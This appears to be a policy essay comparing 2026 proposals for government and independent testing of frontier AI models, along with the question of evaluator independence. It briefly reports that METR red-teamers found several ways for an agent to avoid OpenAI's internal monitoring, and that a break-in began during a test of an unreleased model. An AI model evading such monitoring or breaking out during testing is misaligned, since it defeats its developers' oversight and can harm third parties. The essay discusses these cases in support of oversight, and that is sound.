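The choice between approving and blocking matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Under MONITOR, a model has to wait if nobody has finished assessing it, whereas under a power to block, it is released unless officials object in time. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

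SAFE AI would do the most to address models that developers keep in-house, since government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external use. The American testing centre could also limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might well cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

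The drawback is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months (2^(18/4.7)). The bill would also need many more government testers than the centre can afford now. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

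Supporters of FRONTIER would rather build that industry. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so fixed rules will fail. He wants independent verifiers to compete and be accountable for real-world outcomes. But a verifier that overlooks the risk of a rare catastrophe may look as good as a careful one for years.

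The bill's effect on state law has changed. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft it grew out of the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

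That leaves room for California to act. Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state has already passed laws creating a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

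#### When officials may step in

A power to block can be almost useless if the law sets a bad threshold for using it. The original FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development in cases of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A test can establish that a model helps novices grow a virus, but not whether any of them plans to do so soon, so a developer's lawyers could argue that this kind of risk is never imminent.

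Anthropic's own draft bill had a narrower threshold. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

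On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it included risk assessments before training or internal use, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

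The AI Kill Switch Act's definitions might exclude the incident that prompted it. Two congressmen introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model.

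None of these proposals is law yet. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cautions that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Outside audits may have the best chance of becoming law. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

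### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have started work without waiting for Congress. In September the heads of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

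Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which is more than its other evaluators get. The company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

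The early results are encouraging. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when they started, nobody was monitoring the company's reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. An inspector who saw only finished models would not have found this. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models.

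These evaluators can see a model long before release, or one that the company never plans to release. They can also talk to the people who trained it, which should help with elicitation. But they have access only to companies that invite them, and they have no power to stop anything. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. One of the signatories, FAR.AI, already evaluates models for the European Commission, so it could gain business from such a law.

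### Help for sector regulators

British regulators mostly want money and better coordination. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports evidence from the equality, data protection and communications regulators, three of at least 13 in Britain with some responsibility for AI. The three favoured a coordinating body over a single super-regulator. The equality regulator's budget has been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35% cut. Four digital regulators already share staff and knowledge through a forum they set up in 2020.

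A larger shared team could include specialists in laboratories, chemicals and finance. Secondments would also help. A laboratory inspector could spend six months advising the UK AISI's testers, then return to their regular job knowing what a good evaluation looks like.

The institute could also write tests for others to run. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI, particularly in critical infrastructure. They want the UK Accreditation Service to certify firms that meet those requirements. An energy regulator might then require a power company to have a certified firm test an AI agent before connecting it to control systems. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, would make this cheaper, since several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that ministers would have to widen the institute's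 remit, and that it must avoid overstretching its technical staff.

This plan would improve the testing of products and of the firms that use them, but it would not give a regulator access to a frontier model before release. The three regulators who gave evidence have no power to approve or refuse new AI products in advance.

### Joint testing between countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum where the institutes work together. Its ten founding members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

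In the Network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. A larger exercise in 2025 tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber security. These exercises were meant mainly to improve testing methods, and they were useful because small differences in how two institutes run the same test can change a model's score. Institutes can also test in many languages more easily together than alone. But the exercises are poor evidence that the Network could detect a dangerous new capability early, because neither was designed to find one in an unreleased frontier model.

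Membership does not give a country access to another's closed models, as Britain learned in September. The Commons committee wants ministers to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate cooperation on model access, safety assessments and high-risk releases, and to consider a treaty. Burnham hopes for a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit that November. The UK AISI is due to propose common technical standards well before then, but these would be of limited use to a country without access to the models.

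### The proposals and the five conditions

The table assesses each design against the five conditions of coverage. Where a bill or agreement leaves details open, the entry is a judgement about its likely effect.

| Proposal | Access to the model | A test for the capability | Valid results | Skilled people | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate British regulator | Yes | Incident reports would help | Independent checks would help | Not addressed | Yes |
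| FRONTIER | Yes, for verifiers | Incident reports would help | Depends on the verifiers | Private firms | Yes |
| MONITOR | Yes, for verifiers | Unclear | Depends on the verifiers | Private firms | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI | Yes, including internal models | Incident reports would help | Close access would help | Needs much more money | Yes |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Where developers agree | Open-ended work would help | Close access would help | A few | No |
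| Stronger sector regulators | No | Knowledge of harms would help | Slightly | Partly | Within their sectors |
| International Network | No | Members can share tests | Yes, through better methods | Members can share skills | No |

The bills concentrate on access and powers, which legislators can create by passing a law. Legislation cannot ensure that someone thinks of the right test, but incident reports, whistleblowers and evaluators who are free to explore would all make that more likely.

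### Whether evaluators can be independent

One objection to private evaluators is that they will depend on the companies they test. There are about five frontier developers, so an evaluator that worked equally for all of them would lose about a fifth of its income if one left. A developer could also respond to a critical report by denying the evaluator access to its next model, which would hurt even a nonprofit that took no fees. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator would still want to be hired again.

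Governments can change who chooses and pays the evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could similarly charge developers a levy to pay evaluators, assign the evaluators itself and ask a safety institute to repeat some of the tests.

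The Federation of American Scientists would like to use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which avoid the problem because their contracts restrict outside work. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

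This would mostly remove the dependence on developers, but the centres depend on the government. An administration that has removed a director over ties to a company and stopped its testing centre from publishing could also pressure a contractor. Funding some evaluators through the government and others independently would make it harder for either side to suppress a result.

### Whether safety depends on the model

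Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, object to the whole approach. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a model might write the same persuasive email for a marketing department and for a criminal who adds a malicious link afterwards. A model strict enough to refuse the criminal would also refuse the marketing department, and the criminal could always split a suspicious job into requests that look innocent.

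Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model. Email filters and browsers can block a malicious link no matter who or what wrote the message, and they still work when attackers switch to a model with no safeguards. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this into a case for resilience, arguing that society should prepare for misuse instead of relying on keeping capable models away from people who would misuse them. This approach favours sector regulators, which already oversee hospitals, banks and power companies.

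Much of the evidence supports their view. DNA screening works whichever model the customer used. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a safeguard on a closed model can't be the only defence.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about safety, and the institutes mostly measure capability. Whether a model can take over a simulated company network doesn't depend on why someone asks it to, though it does depend on the tools and computing time testers provide. Capability therefore isn't purely a property of the model either, but testers can vary these conditions and report the results. Narayanan and Kapoor also think outside testing can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Their argument is much stronger against relying on refusals than against having institutes.

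Defences are also needed at the point of harm, but the American rules on chemical security have lapsed. The people who build these defences need early warning of what to prepare for, and a regulator that relies on incident reports can't give them much.
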